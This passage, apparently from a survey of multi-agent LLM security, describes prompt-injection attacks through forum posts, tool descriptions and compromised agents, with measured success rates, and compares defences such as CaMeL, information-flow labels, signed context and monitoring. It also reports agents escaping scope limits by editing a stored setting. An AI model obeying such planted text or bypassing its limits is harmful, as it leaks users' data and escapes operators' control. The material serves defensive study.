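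Warnings were often missing or late. In the forum attack, GPT-5.2 never warned the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 94% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 32%, so in at least 26% of runs the system leaked the session data despite giving a warning. The warning came after the upload because it was in the final answer.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports a similar reversal with text planted for retrieval. Adding an orchestrator and other agents increased the risk, and some of the safety trends from the single-agent tests reversed.

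### An attack that needs more than one agent

Malla and Siby's third attack can't work on a single agent. The shopping agent visits the attacker's review site, which asks for the agent's role and requires a second agent to verify that role. The second agent opens another of the attacker's sites, which tells it to return the task to the shopping agent. Each agent is then waiting for the other, and the run crashes.

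The group's design makes the attack possible, but the attack's success rate varied by model. Across all three settings, it succeeded in 83% of runs on GPT-5.2, 69% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50% on GPT-5.4 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The crash came from how the CrewAI framework handles delegation. A framework that detected circular requests might stop the attack on all four models without any change to the agents.

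In every run without the extra security instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the first site its role, but it then usually recognised the verification request as suspicious. The attack might have got further with a less obvious request.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* describes another failure that requires several agents. A planted tool result misleads a compliance agent, and the orchestrator passes on that agent's approval without checking it. The paper correctly argues that this can't happen in a single-model system, because there is no other agent whose approval the model could trust. But the same model working alone might still accept the planted result and make the same bad decision.

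### How well current models resist planted text

Most figures for the newest models come from tests of a single agent, where developers have made considerable progress. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in late 2025 one very strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The attack therefore seems to have failed in some cases however often the attacker tried.

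Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, did much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. They use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
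| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time on Opus 5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.8. Fifteen attempts raised the rate about tenfold for both models, not far below the almost fifteenfold increase that independent attempts would give. At 0.2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 18%, though the results for Opus 4.5 suggest that the real figure would be lower.

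An attacker who controls a single forum post can make many attempts with it, because each agent that opens the thread is a new attempt and the attacker can edit the post in between. *AgentCanary* (2026), a test of agents in working software environments, identifies this persistence and scale, rather than success on the first try, as the main danger of indirect prompt injection.

The same model can also score very differently on different tests. Opus 4.8's 0.5% comes from the Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports that single attempts by an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its text in response to the model, succeeded 7.03% of the time in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The model did worse in a browser, with a headline figure of 31% before safeguards.

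No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This result is strong but doesn't prove immunity. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true attack success rate could still be about 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it covers.

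In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described the commonly used robustness tests as saturated, meaning that the company's latest models scored too well for the tests to reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model to find new attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own score for GPT-6 Sol, which would mean that about 3% of indirect attacks succeeded. The figure is second-hand, from a small news site, and isn't comparable with the results in the table.

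Independent tests found much larger differences between models. Gray Swan's AI risk tracker includes the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds, which was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude models were close to the best, and open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Bappy and colleagues tested only three models, so the small difference they found may mean only that those three were similarly vulnerable.

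Their abstract makes a narrower claim, that an attack's success depends on the pipeline's structure rather than the model's capability. The part about capability has better support than the part about structure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and resistance depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models on long tasks, also found that greater capability did not by itself make a model more robust. A developer therefore can't assume that the most capable model is the safest, but using a model trained to resist planted text can still make a large difference.

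Attacks that worked on the most robust models in the competition also worked on other models 44 to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on more robust ones. In a pipeline that uses several models, text that successfully attacks the most robust agent may therefore work on the others too.

A good score for resisting planted text applies only to the agent that reads the text. The coder's security in the five-agent pipeline depends on whether it refuses a harmful request from the orchestrator, which it normally obeys. In tests of coding and computer use without the production safeguards, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated.

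## Defences at the boundaries between agents

A model's resistance to planted text protects only the agent that reads it. Developers can also add checks where outside text enters the pipeline, where one agent hands work to another, and just before an action such as sending an email.

### Filters and model training

A filter is a separate model that reads text before the agent does and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Training instead changes the agent's own model so that it ignores planted instructions. Both can look strong in tests that reuse known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. These are the results for planted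 instructions:

| Defence | Type | Attack success after attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Extra text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | A second run of the model for comparison | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

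Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. More than 500 people tried to break the defences in a competition, and together they succeeded in every scenario.

The tests differed between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. The attackers also had ample computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores. An attacker editing a forum post usually has less computing power and information, and Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

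Filters can also stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested one such filter, the Protect AI detector, with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. The detector cut the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 13.2% to 4.4%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 54.3% to 26.5%.

A filter at the system's entrance checks sources and tool results. To defend against a hostile agent, the developer also has to filter the messages between agents, where a harmful request may look like ordinary work.

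### Fixing the permitted calls in advance

Some defences ask a model whether each agent call still serves the user's request, but attackers can evade these alignment checks. ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, restricts the calls themselves:

1. The system draws up a graph of the agent calls it permits.
2. It attaches a rule to each permitted call, which limits when an agent may make that call.
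3. During the run, it compares every call with the graph and the rule, and blocks any call that doesn't comply.

Summarising a forum thread requires only calls between the orchestrator and the web researcher. If the graph allows only those calls, a false error on the page may still persuade the orchestrator to ask the coder for help, but the call will fail. If the user asks the pipeline to find a fix in the thread and apply it, the graph must include the coder, and security then depends on the rule for that call. The graph, the rules and the program that enforces them must all stay out of the attacker's reach. The defence works for any entry point if the attack needs a forbidden call, but it can't detect false content in a permitted report.

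IPIGuard applies a similar restriction to the tool calls of a single agent. Before reading any outside data, the agent plans its tool calls as a graph, in which a link between two calls means that one needs the other's result. Some values, such as the amount on a bill, stay blank until an earlier call supplies them. While working through the graph, the agent can add calls that only read data, but not calls that change anything.

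An attacker can still succeed if the plan already contains the kind of call the attack needs. For example, if the user wants to pay a bill, planted text might change the recipient. IPIGuard therefore lets the model respond to a planted instruction with a simulated call, which has no effect, before it fills in the real one.

With GPT-4o mini, IPIGuard cut the average attack success rate from 13.2% to 0.7%. The agent completed 67% of ordinary tasks, compared with 68% without a defence, but used more than twice as many input tokens. Most of the security came from the fixed plan. Against the most successful of the four attacks, the plan alone cut the success rate from 27.2% to 3.2%, but the agent completed only 52.6% of ordinary tasks. Allowing additional read-only calls restored most of the lost performance.

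In a pipeline with secrets, a read-only call can leak data, since opening a web address can also send data to the site's owner. This makes An and colleagues' argument that read-only calls are safe because they change nothing less convincing. They used fixed attacks, so Nasr and colleagues' warning applies to their results too. They also leave out attacks that only change what the agent writes, which excludes most false facts.

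### Separating the plan from outside data

CaMeL, a defence by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), uses two language models within one agent. The first reads only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a program that specifies which tools to call. The second reads outside text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and can check a security policy before every call. A web page can therefore influence the content of a summary but can't add a step to the program.

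*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Those results are for single agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave every agent in a group its own CaMeL and found that an attack could still get through.

In their demonstration, the user asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a planted instruction. The instruction did not reach the database agent's planner or the orchestrator's planner. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to a notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as the user's words. That agent also emailed the data to an outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text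 becomes a trusted instruction when it passes between agents.

The problem is provably general. In any system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, some legitimate request will make one agent read the tool's result and use it to write its next instruction to another agent. The second agent's plan then depends on untrusted text, however well each agent protects itself.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner sees the instruction but not the contents of the variables, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator directs two to four specialists, with 949 attack cases per model:

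| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past individual CaMeL used boundary laundering. The low rates in the middle column may underestimate the problem, since the benchmark's attacks come from a single-agent test and don't target the boundary between agents. The benchmark also provides little information about GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed against it.

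On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because a planner had to commit to a program before seeing the data. When a result is incomplete, an ordinary agent can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow a branch that its planner anticipated.

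Those branches also give an attacker some influence. If the orchestrator's program calls the coder whenever a page fails to load, an attacker could trigger that call with a false error, but couldn't use the planted text to write the coder's instructions. The interpreter also misses some indirect dependencies, where an untrusted value determines which of two trusted values the program uses. The design covers only tree-shaped systems, in which each agent has one parent, so it doesn't yet apply to group chats or shared memory.

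Multi-CaMeL protects against instructions planted in sources and tool results. It does not protect against a hostile tool's description, because the planner has to trust descriptions to write the program. IPIGuard has the same weakness.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and allows or blocks actions based on those labels. An integrity label records whether the data is trustworthy, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a text that combines them.

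*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the test for a tool call as

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

where ℓ is the label of the context that produced the call, ℓᵢ is the label of one argument, and π_f and πᵢ are the limits set by the policy. The symbol ⊑ means "no more restricted than". For example, a mail tool might require that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send the message and that every recipient may read its contents.

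*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that runs this check before each consequential call. One untrusted page would make the whole context untrusted, so FIDES can store the page in a variable that the planner doesn't read. A second model without tools can then extract a value from the page in a restricted format, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer.

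FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Hiding text from the planner was not enough by itself, because practical attacks still succeeded with the policies off. With enforcement on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. It completed 6.3% fewer without enforcement. Costa and colleagues assume that the system prompt and tool descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES doesn't cover poisoned descriptions. It would restrict a hostile agent's messages only if the system labelled them as untrusted.

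Labels can also spread until they block useful work. In the five-agent pipeline, the web researcher's report makes the orchestrator's context untrusted. A strict policy would then prevent it from asking the mail agent to send even the email that the user wanted. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this process, known as label creep, without using any language models. Their measure of lost utility is the share of tool calls that introduce sensitive information or run after an agent has received it:

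L = sensitive calls / all calls

In tasks of 20 calls, of which four introduced sensitive information, the hub increased this share by about 5 points over the ideal arrangement for the task. A hierarchy added 4 points and a ring added 3. A mesh added nothing, because every agent could contact every other directly and, unlike in a group chat, messages went only to the agents that needed them. But a mesh has more connections to monitor.

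Restricting the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread, but no design eliminated it. Gregory and colleagues therefore conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels. They counted affected calls, not failed tasks, and a real policy might permit many of those calls.

### Credentials and signed context

A credential proves which agent sent a message, so it can stop an impostor. A signature over the message can expose an interceptor who alters it. A credential doesn't stop a hostile agent, which has a valid one of its own.

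Signatures also don't show whether a change was legitimate. In *Continuity*, Zheng and Yang (2026) describe a system in which a security check approves a payment to a merchant and another component then converts the merchant's name into an account number. If that component substitutes the attacker's account, it can validly sign the altered payment. A final check that looks only at the signature and the type of action will accept it.

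Continuity keeps a verifiable record from the original request to the final action:

1. A trusted issuer signs a grant that specifies the user, the task and its limits.
2. Each component signs what it received and what it passed on, using a key that is valid only for its own role.
3. A change to a protected value requires evidence from a separate trusted party, such as a directory of account numbers.
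4. The component that performs the action accepts only a single-use permit for exactly that action, and first checks that nobody has revoked the grant.

A value from an untrusted source can affect a protected field only if a trusted validator approves that value for that purpose. In the finance example, the validator can approve an invoice amount between 1 and 20,000 cents.

The researchers tested 32 kinds of fault in each of four areas, with 20 versions of each, making 2,560 attacks in total. None caused a harmful effect under Continuity, while the strongest incomplete combination of controls allowed harm in 65.6% of them. Continuity completed all 700 harmless tasks and referred all 200 tasks with unapproved outside values for review. Creating and checking the record, issuing the permit and carrying out the action took a median of 7 milliseconds in total.

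These results show that the prototype enforces its own rules, but they can't be used to estimate real attack rates, because Zheng and Yang generated the faults themselves and used no language model. The guarantee depends on the issuers, validators, keys and final checks, and it doesn't cover an action that can bypass the final check. A source, tool or ordinary agent can't create authority under this scheme, but any of them can still supply a false value that a validator accepts.

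### Giving each agent less authority

Least privilege means giving a component only the access it needs. An agent that chooses the scope of its own requests can defeat this principle even when a server checks permissions. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, studied a service that holds data for several customers. A hotel manager, for example, may have access to several hotels but be working on only one. If the agent names the hotel in each tool call, an attacker's planted text can make it name another, and the server will accept the request because the manager has access to both.

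This happened in all 26 attempts to read data from outside the task. Removing the hotel from the tool's parameters stopped the agent from making such requests through the tool. But in 12 of 56 trials, agents escaped the restriction by altering a stored setting that defined their scope. Baig and colleagues therefore recommend taking the scope from a signed credential that the agent can't change, and enforcing it below the agent. One version of this check made database queries 57 times slower, though a different query design avoided most of the delay where the database had a suitable index.

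In the five-agent pipeline, the file reader could receive a credential for a single folder, and the mail agent could send only to addresses that the user had approved. These limits help no matter which resource the attacker controls, but they don't protect the files in that folder or ensure that a report about them is accurate.

Meta proposed a simpler design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two" (2025). Without human supervision, an agent should do no more than two of these things in one session: read untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. Following the rule doesn't guarantee a particular attack success rate.

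As with the lethal trifecta, developers have to apply the rule to the whole pipeline, not to each agent. For the forum summary, the developer could disconnect the file reader, coder and mail agent without affecting the summary. A person would have to approve any task that needs all three abilities, and must be able to see what the action will do.

### Requiring several agents to agree

A quorum rule can require several agents to approve an action. The vote count and the list of members must be trustworthy. If the agents have to establish the result among themselves, the Byzantine bound limits how many of them can be compromised. A higher threshold makes it harder for compromised agents to force an action through, but easier for them to block one.

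Suppose five agents review an action and one is hostile. Each honest agent approves a legitimate action 90% of the time and wrongly approves a harmful one 10% of the time, independently of the others. The hostile agent always votes for the wrong decision:

| Approvals required | Legitimate actions that pass | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 of 5 | 66% | 0.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 0.01% |

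A stricter rule blocks more attacks but makes it easier for the hostile agent to stop legitimate work. The five reviews also take several times as much computation as one. The last column does not apply if all the honest agents rely on the same false page, since they may all approve. Amayuelas and colleagues' debates are only partial evidence for such a rule, because their agents voted on answers, not actions.

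### Monitoring the graph

A monitor can look for attacks that no single agent would detect. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a run as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose links are messages and tool calls. A language model checks for an agent acting outside its role, a suspicious message, or a path in which several ordinary steps add up to an attack. In the pipeline, it might detect that a request to summarise a thread had led the coder to run a file.

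SentinelAgent's monitor can raise an alert or intervene, but it must have access to the whole run and stay beyond the attacker's control. It could cover all three entry points. The evidence is two case studies, of an email assistant and Microsoft's Magentic-One, which show that the method can find attacks but not how many it would miss. The monitor's language model has to read text that the attacker may have written. Monitoring can also interfere with harmless requests, as the guard that Rahman and colleagues tested did.

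### The five-agent pipeline under these checks

Four attacks on the pipeline show how the defences differ. In the first, a forum post uses a false error to get the coder to run a file. In the second, the page-fetching tool's description contains a planted rule. In the third, a hostile file reader invents a contract clause. In the fourth, the forum post gives the wrong version number for a software fix. The outcomes below follow from the designs and are not measurements:

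| Defence | False error | Poisoned description | Invented clause | Wrong version number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or training | May stop it | May stop it | Passes | Passes |
| Permitted calls | Stops it if the graph leaves out the coder | Blocks forbidden calls | Passes | Passes |
| Multi-CaMeL | Can't add the file to the plan | May influence the plan | Passes | Passes |
| Information-flow labels | Can block the coder | Passes if the label is trusted | Passes unless an action depends on it | Passes in a summary |
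| Signed context | Blocks an action without a grant | Blocks actions beyond the grant | Passes if a trusted validator accepts it | Passes if a trusted validator accepts it |
| Least privilege | Stops it if the coder is disconnected | Limits the damage | Passes | Passes |
| Quorum | Depends on independent reviewers | Depends on who reads it | Fails only if others can read the contract | Passes if all read the same post |

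The wrong version number gets through because the pipeline is designed to pass on what the web researcher reports. No agent exceeds its permissions, and the summary triggers no protected action. If the user then installs the wrong version, the harm occurs outside the system. A confidentiality check does not block a public version number, and a signature can prove only that the number came unchanged from the web researcher.

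Provenance helps only if someone uses it. For example, the summary could include the source of the number, one anonymous post, and the orchestrator could then compare the number with the software company's release notes. The invented clause is harder to check because only the file reader can open the contract. Giving another agent read access to the contract would allow a comparison, but would also give the attacker another way to reach it.

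### Recovering after an attack

Deleting the forum post stops new agents from reading it, but it doesn't remove the copies in summaries, plans and memory. Restarts didn't remove planted text in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and verbal corrections didn't neutralise it in Xu and colleagues' tests. An operator must therefore find and delete the stored text, or restore the memory to its state before the attack.

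If every summary and memory entry records its sources, an operator can use this provenance to find paraphrases of planted text that they might otherwise miss. Starting each task with a fresh context also helps, as long as the agent doesn't reload contaminated notes. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that an agent's earlier conversations may contain outputs derived from untrusted data, so reusing them could bring old planted text into a new task.

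The operator also has to withdraw any authority that the attack obtained. A credential remains valid after the post disappears, and another agent may hold a permit for an action that hasn't happened yet. Continuity checks for revocation immediately before the action, so a permit issued under a revoked grant fails. This check can't recall an email or recover a stolen password, so the user has to replace exposed credentials and the operator has to reverse completed actions one by one where still possible.

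## How the attack surface has been surveyed and measured

A developer who has added some of these defences still needs to know which attacks remain possible. To work this out, the developer needs a way to divide up the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can influence the system. Published surveys divide it by the part of the system under attack, by how open the system is, by the relations between agents, or by the route an attack takes through a run. An attack through a forum post, for example, falls into a different category under each scheme and is grouped with different attacks and remedies.

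### Dividing by layer

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent system into seven layers, each defined by something the system trusts:

| Layer | What the system trusts | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The trained model | A backdoor in the model's weights |
| Cognitive | The agent's own reasoning | A false premise that changes the plan |
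| Memory | Retrieved text | A poisoned document |
| Tool execution | The results of tools | Indirect prompt injection |
| Coordination | Messages from other agents | A compromised agent |
| Ecosystem | Installed software and tool servers | A malicious MCP server |
| Governance | Logs of what the agents did | Harm that nobody can trace |

Chu also sorts attacks by how long after planting the harm occurs: within one model call, later in the same session, or in a later session. A fourth class covers harm that doesn't depend on sessions, such as a backdoor that waits for a trigger or a slow drift in an agent's behaviour. In an invented example, a customer sends a support agent a PDF with hidden text about refunds, and the agent stores the text as a rule. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, the agent follows the rule and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Neither session's log contains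 the whole attack, so a monitor that checks one session at a time would miss it.

The survey's formal result concerns a defence d that reads data from only one layer. If an attack leaves that layer's data unchanged, then

Pr[ d alerts | attack ] = Pr[ d alerts | no attack ]

This follows almost directly from the assumptions, and it doesn't cover attacks that move between layers. The forum post appears in a tool's result, then a message, then the orchestrator's notes, so a check at any of these points could detect it. The narrower practical lesson is that a scan of the MCP server's software can't detect a command in a page that the server fetches.

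Chu placed 116 papers on a grid of layers and time classes, with 144 placements in total because some papers fit several cells. Only nine placements (6.3%) combine the top three layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) with the two slowest time classes. Chu interprets this as neglect of the most severe threats. However, those layers hold 38 placements and those time classes hold 39, so about ten (38 × 39 / 144) would fall in the overlap if layer and time were unrelated. Researchers have studied those layers and time classes less than the others, but the grid shows no extra neglect of the combination. Chu also does not score the severity of individual threats, which is necessary to support a claim about severity and research effort.

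### Dividing by openness

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025, revised 2026) distinguishes three levels of system. A single agent consists of a model, memory, reasoning patterns, tools and guardrails. A closed multi-agent system adds coordination, messages and shared checks under one operator's control. In an open system, agents from different developers find each other and work together, which requires common protocols, registration, vetting and rules for the whole network.

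They argue that every component that adds a capability also adds something to attack. For example, an agent that revises its work in response to criticism can correct its mistakes, but an attacker who supplies the criticism can tell it that its plan is too cautious. The agent may then remove a safety limit as part of an ordinary revision.

This scheme emphasizes how agents join a system. In a closed system the developer chooses the agents, while an open one needs a procedure for deciding which outside agents may join. "Closed" refers only to the choice of agents, so the five-agent pipeline is closed even though its web researcher opens posts that anyone could have written.

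### Dividing by relations or by type of attack

Other surveys start from the interactions between agents. Yang and colleagues place *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* and a survey by Hammond and colleagues in this group, which emphasises communication, trust, topology, governance and collective behaviour. This approach suits problems such as collusion, where each agent's messages may look harmless but the pattern they form is dangerous. It is less useful for deciding which program should check a particular tool call.

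The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a Top 10 list of risks for LLM applications, sorted by type of attack. Chu uses five known attacks to compare this list with the seven layers. Three of the attacks fall under OWASP's heading of prompt injection, but they belong to different layers and each needs a different defence. PoisonedRAG belongs to the memory layer, a jailbreak that spreads between agents belongs to the coordination layer, and an optimised string of characters that defeats a model's safety training belongs to the foundation layer.

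The other two attacks fall under insecure plugin design. In one, planted text in a project's files made GitHub Copilot run commands. In the other, which the security company Snyk reported in September 2025, an MCP server for the email service Postmark secretly sent copies of outgoing mail to an attacker. Isolating tool output would help against the planted text, but the Postmark server was itself malicious, so the remedy there is to verify the server before connecting it. This comparison leaves out OWASP's separate guidance on agentic systems.

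### Following an attack through a run

Yang and colleagues organise 197 works by the route an attack takes from the attacker's starting position, through the points where agents interact, to a failure of the whole system. They count a system as multi-agent if it has at least two participants that can be addressed separately and affect each other, which excludes a planner, critic and verifier working inside one agent.

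The attacker can start from one of four positions. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, and a user-level adversary works through an authorised user's interface. A member adversary controls one or more agents, and an infrastructure adversary controls a shared component.

The forum post illustrates the six interfaces an attack may cross. The post enters the system through *admission*. The web researcher's report to the orchestrator is a *message transfer*, and the orchestrator's notes are *state propagation* because they can influence a later task. When the mail agent acts on the orchestrator's request, the attack crosses *authority transfer and action*. If several agents had to approve the email, their vote would be a *collective commitment*. *Detection and intervention* covers any monitor that watches these steps and can stop them.

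The attack may end in one or more of seven risks:

| Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Containment failure | Planted influence leaves the agent where it entered and keeps working elsewhere |
| Loss of independence | Agents that should supply separate evidence depend on each other or on one source |
| Collective-decision failure | The attacker changes a vote, a consensus or another group decision |
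| Goal failure | Interaction moves the system away from its authorised objective |
| Confidentiality breach | Protected information reaches an agent or observer with no right to it |
| Authorisation failure | An instruction or delegated power has effects beyond its original purpose |
| Availability failure | One attack degrades the service for other agents |

From the literature, the researchers derive eight recurring paths. The table gives the typical form of each:

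| Path | Attacker's position | Interfaces | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and combination | External, user | Admission, messages, group decisions | Decision, authorisation |
| Spread and persistence | External, member | Admission, messages, state | Containment |
| Routing and role manipulation | Member, infrastructure | Admission, messages, group decisions | Containment, decision, authorisation |
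| Coordinated manipulation | Member | Messages, group decisions | Independence, decision |
| Steering by peers or stored state | Member | Messages, state, group decisions | Goal |
| Leakage between agents | User, member, infrastructure | Messages, state, actions | Confidentiality |
| Delegation of authority | External, member | Messages, state, actions | Authorisation |
| Interference with shared resources | Member, infrastructure | Messages, actions, detection | Availability |

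One run can combine several paths. Planted text might enter by the first, persist by the second and reach the mail agent by the seventh. A defence that blocks one of these steps may leave another route open. The evidence for the paths is uneven. The researchers call it sparse for steering and for shared resources. For shared resources, the only direct evidence they list is CORBA, the attack that spreads blocking from agent to agent.

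They also compare defences by five properties: the path a defence should break, what it can observe, when it can intervene, which components it must trust and what it can recover. ControlValve, for example, can block a forbidden call before it happens, but it doesn't remove planted text from the orchestrator's notes, so recovery needs a separate mechanism.

### One page, one tool and one agent under each scheme

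In the table below, the entries for layers and OWASP's list follow Chu's placement of similar attacks, and the others apply each scheme's definitions:

| Scheme | One poisoned web page | One malicious tool | One compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Tool execution, or memory if the page is in a document store | Ecosystem | Coordination |
| Openness | A single agent's source of knowledge | A single agent's tools, or vetting in an open system | Messages between agents, or registration in an open system |
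| Relations and governance | Outside influence that spreads between agents | Trust in a third party | Trust between members |
| OWASP's LLM list | Prompt injection | Insecure plugin design | Prompt injection |
| Path through the run | External adversary | External adversary | Member adversary |

The layers separate all three attackers and help a developer decide where to put a check. They are less suited to an attack that moves between layers. For example, a hostile tool belongs to the ecosystem layer when the developer installs it, but its results arrive through the tool execution layer, and a developer who verified the server only at installation would not check those results.

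The path scheme, by contrast, shows how a forum post and a compromised agent can lead to the same unauthorised email. But it gives the page and the tool the same starting position, although only the tool can adapt its response to each call. Yang and colleagues recognise that position alone doesn't determine what an attacker can do, and ask researchers to specify the attacker's capabilities separately.

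The eight typical paths also don't cover every attack. Leakage usually starts with a user, a member or the infrastructure, but Triedman and colleagues stole personal data through a web page. An outside tool can also waste an agent's tokens, although interference with shared resources typically starts inside the system. The researchers present the paths as recurring patterns, so these cases don't contradict them.

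None of the schemes clearly separates false facts from planted commands. PoisonedRAG falls under OWASP's prompt injection heading even though its most successful version contained no command. In the path scheme, a wrong answer is a security failure only if it violates a stated protected property. A map built around agents' interactions can therefore easily omit a forum post that puts the wrong version number in a summary.

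### What interaction adds to an attack

An attack on a multi-agent system may owe nothing to there being several agents. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish four roles that interaction can play. The tests by Malla and Siby, which ran the same attacks against one agent and against seven, supply examples of the first three:

| Role of interaction | What a comparison would show | Example |
|---|---|---|
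| Inherited | The effect stays much the same without the interaction | A fake login page obtained the password from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100% of runs with one agent and with seven |
| Amplified | The attack is possible without the interaction, which changes its likelihood, reach, persistence or damage | The forum remedy succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6% of runs with one agent and 58% with seven |
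| Created by combination | The effect appears only when agents or steps are combined | Two agents each wait for the other until the run crashes |
| Existing only between agents | The protected property involves several agents | A hostile member manipulates a quorum |

For the first three roles, the natural test is to remove the interaction and run the attack again. This doesn't work for the fourth role, because a lone agent has no quorum to manipulate. The researcher instead has to keep the group and change something within it, such as who may vote or which agents can exchange messages.

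Even a well-designed comparison can leave the group's role uncertain. An attack that always succeeds against one agent can't succeed more often against a group, so the login result may hide some amplification. An attack that fails in all 36 runs against one agent could still have a true success rate of up to about 8%, in which case the group would amplify the attack rather than create it.

An attack can also succeed less often against a group, as the forum remedy did with GPT-5.2. Yang and colleagues accept that the same design may raise or lower risk, but they don't label reductions separately.

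### The audit of 44 evaluations

Of the 197 works, 44 mainly evaluate security. Yang and colleagues reviewed the papers for 43 of them and the software archive for the other, which has no paper. Forty-two of the 44 test an attack or a failure, and 16 of those also test a defence. The remaining two measure privacy without an attacker.

| Feature | Works out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Include an attacker who controls an agent | 34 |
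| Include an external attacker, such as one who controls a page or an outside tool | 10 |
| Keep the membership fixed | 42 |
| Compute an attack success rate | 13 |
| Use full records of the run | 20 |
| State the exact number of agents | 18 |

The first two rows count the entries in the audit's list of works. These counts don't match the attacker's practical options, since a forum post is much easier to place than a hostile agent. Only six works, including *TAMAS*, cover both kinds of attacker, so few of the listed works could compare these entry points within one test.

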